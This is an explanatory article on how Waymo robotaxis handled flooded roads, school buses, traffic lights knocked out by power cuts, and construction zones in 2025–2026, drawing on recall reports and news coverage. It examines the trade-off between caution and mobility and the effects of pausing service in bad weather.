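On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept it into a creek. The car had detected the water, so training it to recognise floods would not have been enough without also making it stop.

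Electrek (2026) described the recall as an over-the-air software update. According to the recall report, Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident. Weather-related controls and map changes kept the cars out of conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures did not change what a car would do if it reached deep water anyway, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

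A month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove onto a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and got out by itself. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge, while other cars were getting through in the next lane, where the water was shallower. Her trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

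Waymo said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that another car, with nobody inside, "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that this car drove onto the flooded road and got stuck. Waymo's wording leaves unclear whether the car stopped before the water or in it, which is the main thing one would need to know to judge the system.

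The weather controls did not keep the cars away from the flood, at least partly because no alert came in time. Waymo says that alerts are only one of the signals it uses. It did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. A car that had learned to handle deep water could do so regardless of the water's source.

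Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and several Texas cities and said it was working on further software safeguards. San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918, with 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain downtown. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause service until about 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor counted at least five Waymos stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded intersection before remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

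It is unclear whether Waymo had installed its final remedy by then. The recall covered only faster roads, so it may not have applied to some of these city streets. The storm therefore can't be used to judge whether the final remedy works, but Waymo still had not solved the wider problem of flooded streets seven months after the San Antonio accident.

### Driving in or stopping in the road

Some later failures were almost the opposite of the one in San Antonio. Traffic Technology Today reported that, according to witnesses, a Waymo stalled because of water on a road in Austin in early May while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. In San Francisco, one car stopped in the lane with the least water and blocked it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars there as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through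 water.

A car that becomes more cautious about water will drive into fewer deep floods, but it will also refuse to cross more floods that are shallow enough to drive through. The invented figures below show what could happen at 1,000 flooded places, 100 of them too deep to cross.

| How the car decides | Deep floods it enters | Shallow floods it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only if the water is very likely to be deep | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
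| Stops unless the water is very likely to be shallow | 5 of 100 | 270 of 900 |
| Same caution, with better estimates of depth | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 |

The first and second rows differ only in the threshold for stopping. With the second row's threshold, the car enters 25 fewer deep floods but makes 225 more unnecessary stops, each of which may block a road. To reduce both errors, as in the third row, the car has to judge depth better.

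Judging the depth of floodwater is hard because muddy water hides the road surface, which may be the most useful signal. A car could instead compare the waterline with stored road heights, or watch how other vehicles get through. Waymo said in 2025 that its system learned about winter conditions from other road users. But Knudsen's car took the deeper lane even though traffic was moving in the shallower one.

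The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's changes made the cars better at judging water or only more cautious. People are more likely to film a car that gets stuck than one that takes another street. Outsiders would need to know how many floods the cars met before and after each change, how deep the water was, and what each car did. Waymo does not appear to have published that data. Judging depth is also a problem on unploughed streets, where a drift may be a few centimetres deep or deep enough to trap the car.

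### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo's trouble with school buses also came from a conflict between stopping and moving. American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software was designed to keep cars from blocking buses too. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

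Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent out a software correction between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, when some cars still lacked the new software, so we can't tell from the recall report whether the correction worked.

FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reports that Austin's school district released videos of Waymos passing its buses. Waymo reportedly collected training data on the district's buses, and the district reportedly recorded more violations after the software update. If so, the mistake Waymo corrected was not the only cause of the violations. This is discouraging for blizzards, because school buses run every school day, look much alike and have standard lights. Varied examples of them should be far easier to collect than varied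 examples of whiteouts.

The case also shows that an update to one part of a system can make its behaviour worse elsewhere. Waymo noticed the problem within about two months because its cars meet school buses constantly. They drive on ice less often, so a release that made them worse at it could go unnoticed on the road for months.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Footage showed Waymos piling up at intersections, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. Waymo (2025) said that its approach had worked in smaller power cuts. The number of failed signals overwhelmed the staff who assist the cars remotely, according to *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

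A remote team large enough for ordinary days can be too small in a storm, when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every 50 hours, and each request takes three minutes. One person working continuously could cover the average load. If a power cut or snowstorm makes every moving car need help twice an hour, even 30 staff can handle only 600 requests an hour. Within two hours, nearly 700 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting for help or receiving it.

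Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests for help, but only another large power cut would fully test it. Crossing more decisively is also risky, because police often direct traffic when signals fail. Police in Austin have reported that robotaxis failed to follow officers' hand signals, according to FOX 4.

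Waymo has had similar trouble with road construction. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides in four cities while it changed its software for construction zones, and in July it filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three Waymos entered an active construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Public accounts don't give dates for all the incidents, so it is hard to tell how many happened after Waymo changed the software.

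### Declining to drive

A robotaxi company can avoid many of these problems by pausing service in bad weather. Waymo paused its Bay Area service on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. It paused service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, before storms expected in Thanksgiving week. The company wrote that operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads.

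Withdrawing the cars needs no training data from the storm and protects against dangers that nobody has thought of, so it partly answers Koopman's heavy tail of surprises. It also keeps stalled cars out of the way of ambulances and snowploughs. A company can withdraw every car it owns, which a city can't do with human drivers because it can only ask them to stay at home. The mayor had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel that week, and he welcomed Waymo's decision.

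How well pausing works depends on the forecast. Suppose a city has ten dangerous storms in a few years, warnings come before nine of them, and only one warning in three is followed by a dangerous storm. A company that pauses for every warning will pause 27 times, 18 of them unnecessarily, and will still have cars on the road during the one storm that comes without a warning.

A car caught this way needs somewhere safe to stop, and finding such a place takes driving skill. Knudsen's car was right to pull over, but it pulled over into deep water. In a blizzard, a snowbank may cover the kerb, and a car that stops in the lane may block a plough. Waymo said in March that its cars could already detect snowbanks and steer around them, but that it was still improving where they dropped people off. A rider who arrives at a snowbank can press a button to make the car pull ahead, but an empty car has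 nobody aboard to press it.

Remote staff can help with single cases, as they did twice for Knudsen, and map changes can prevent some repeat failures. In Denver, someone moved a road-closure sign, and a Waymo drove into a farmers' market after its software treated the sign as the edge of the road. City officials said Waymo had since changed the times when its cars treat that road as closed. This should protect that market, but it would not help a car that came across a moved sign elsewhere.

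Pausing service is hardest on riders, some of whom have no car and most need a ride when it is too cold or wet to walk. When Waymo paused for Thanksgiving week, it did not say when service would return. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was the right response in the short term, but that robotaxis will eventually have to run in bad weather, because the rest of the world has to keep working too.

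Human taxi drivers decide for themselves whether to drive in bad weather, so some usually keep working. Knudsen got home from her flooded trip with a human Uber driver, who arrived in about 20 minutes. If robotaxis had replaced most of the city's drivers, one company's decision to suspend service could have removed most of the alternatives at once.

When a robotaxi service pauses for bad weather, only test cars can collect data on that weather. Smith expects Waymo to need more data on floods, and said this "probably means a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving".
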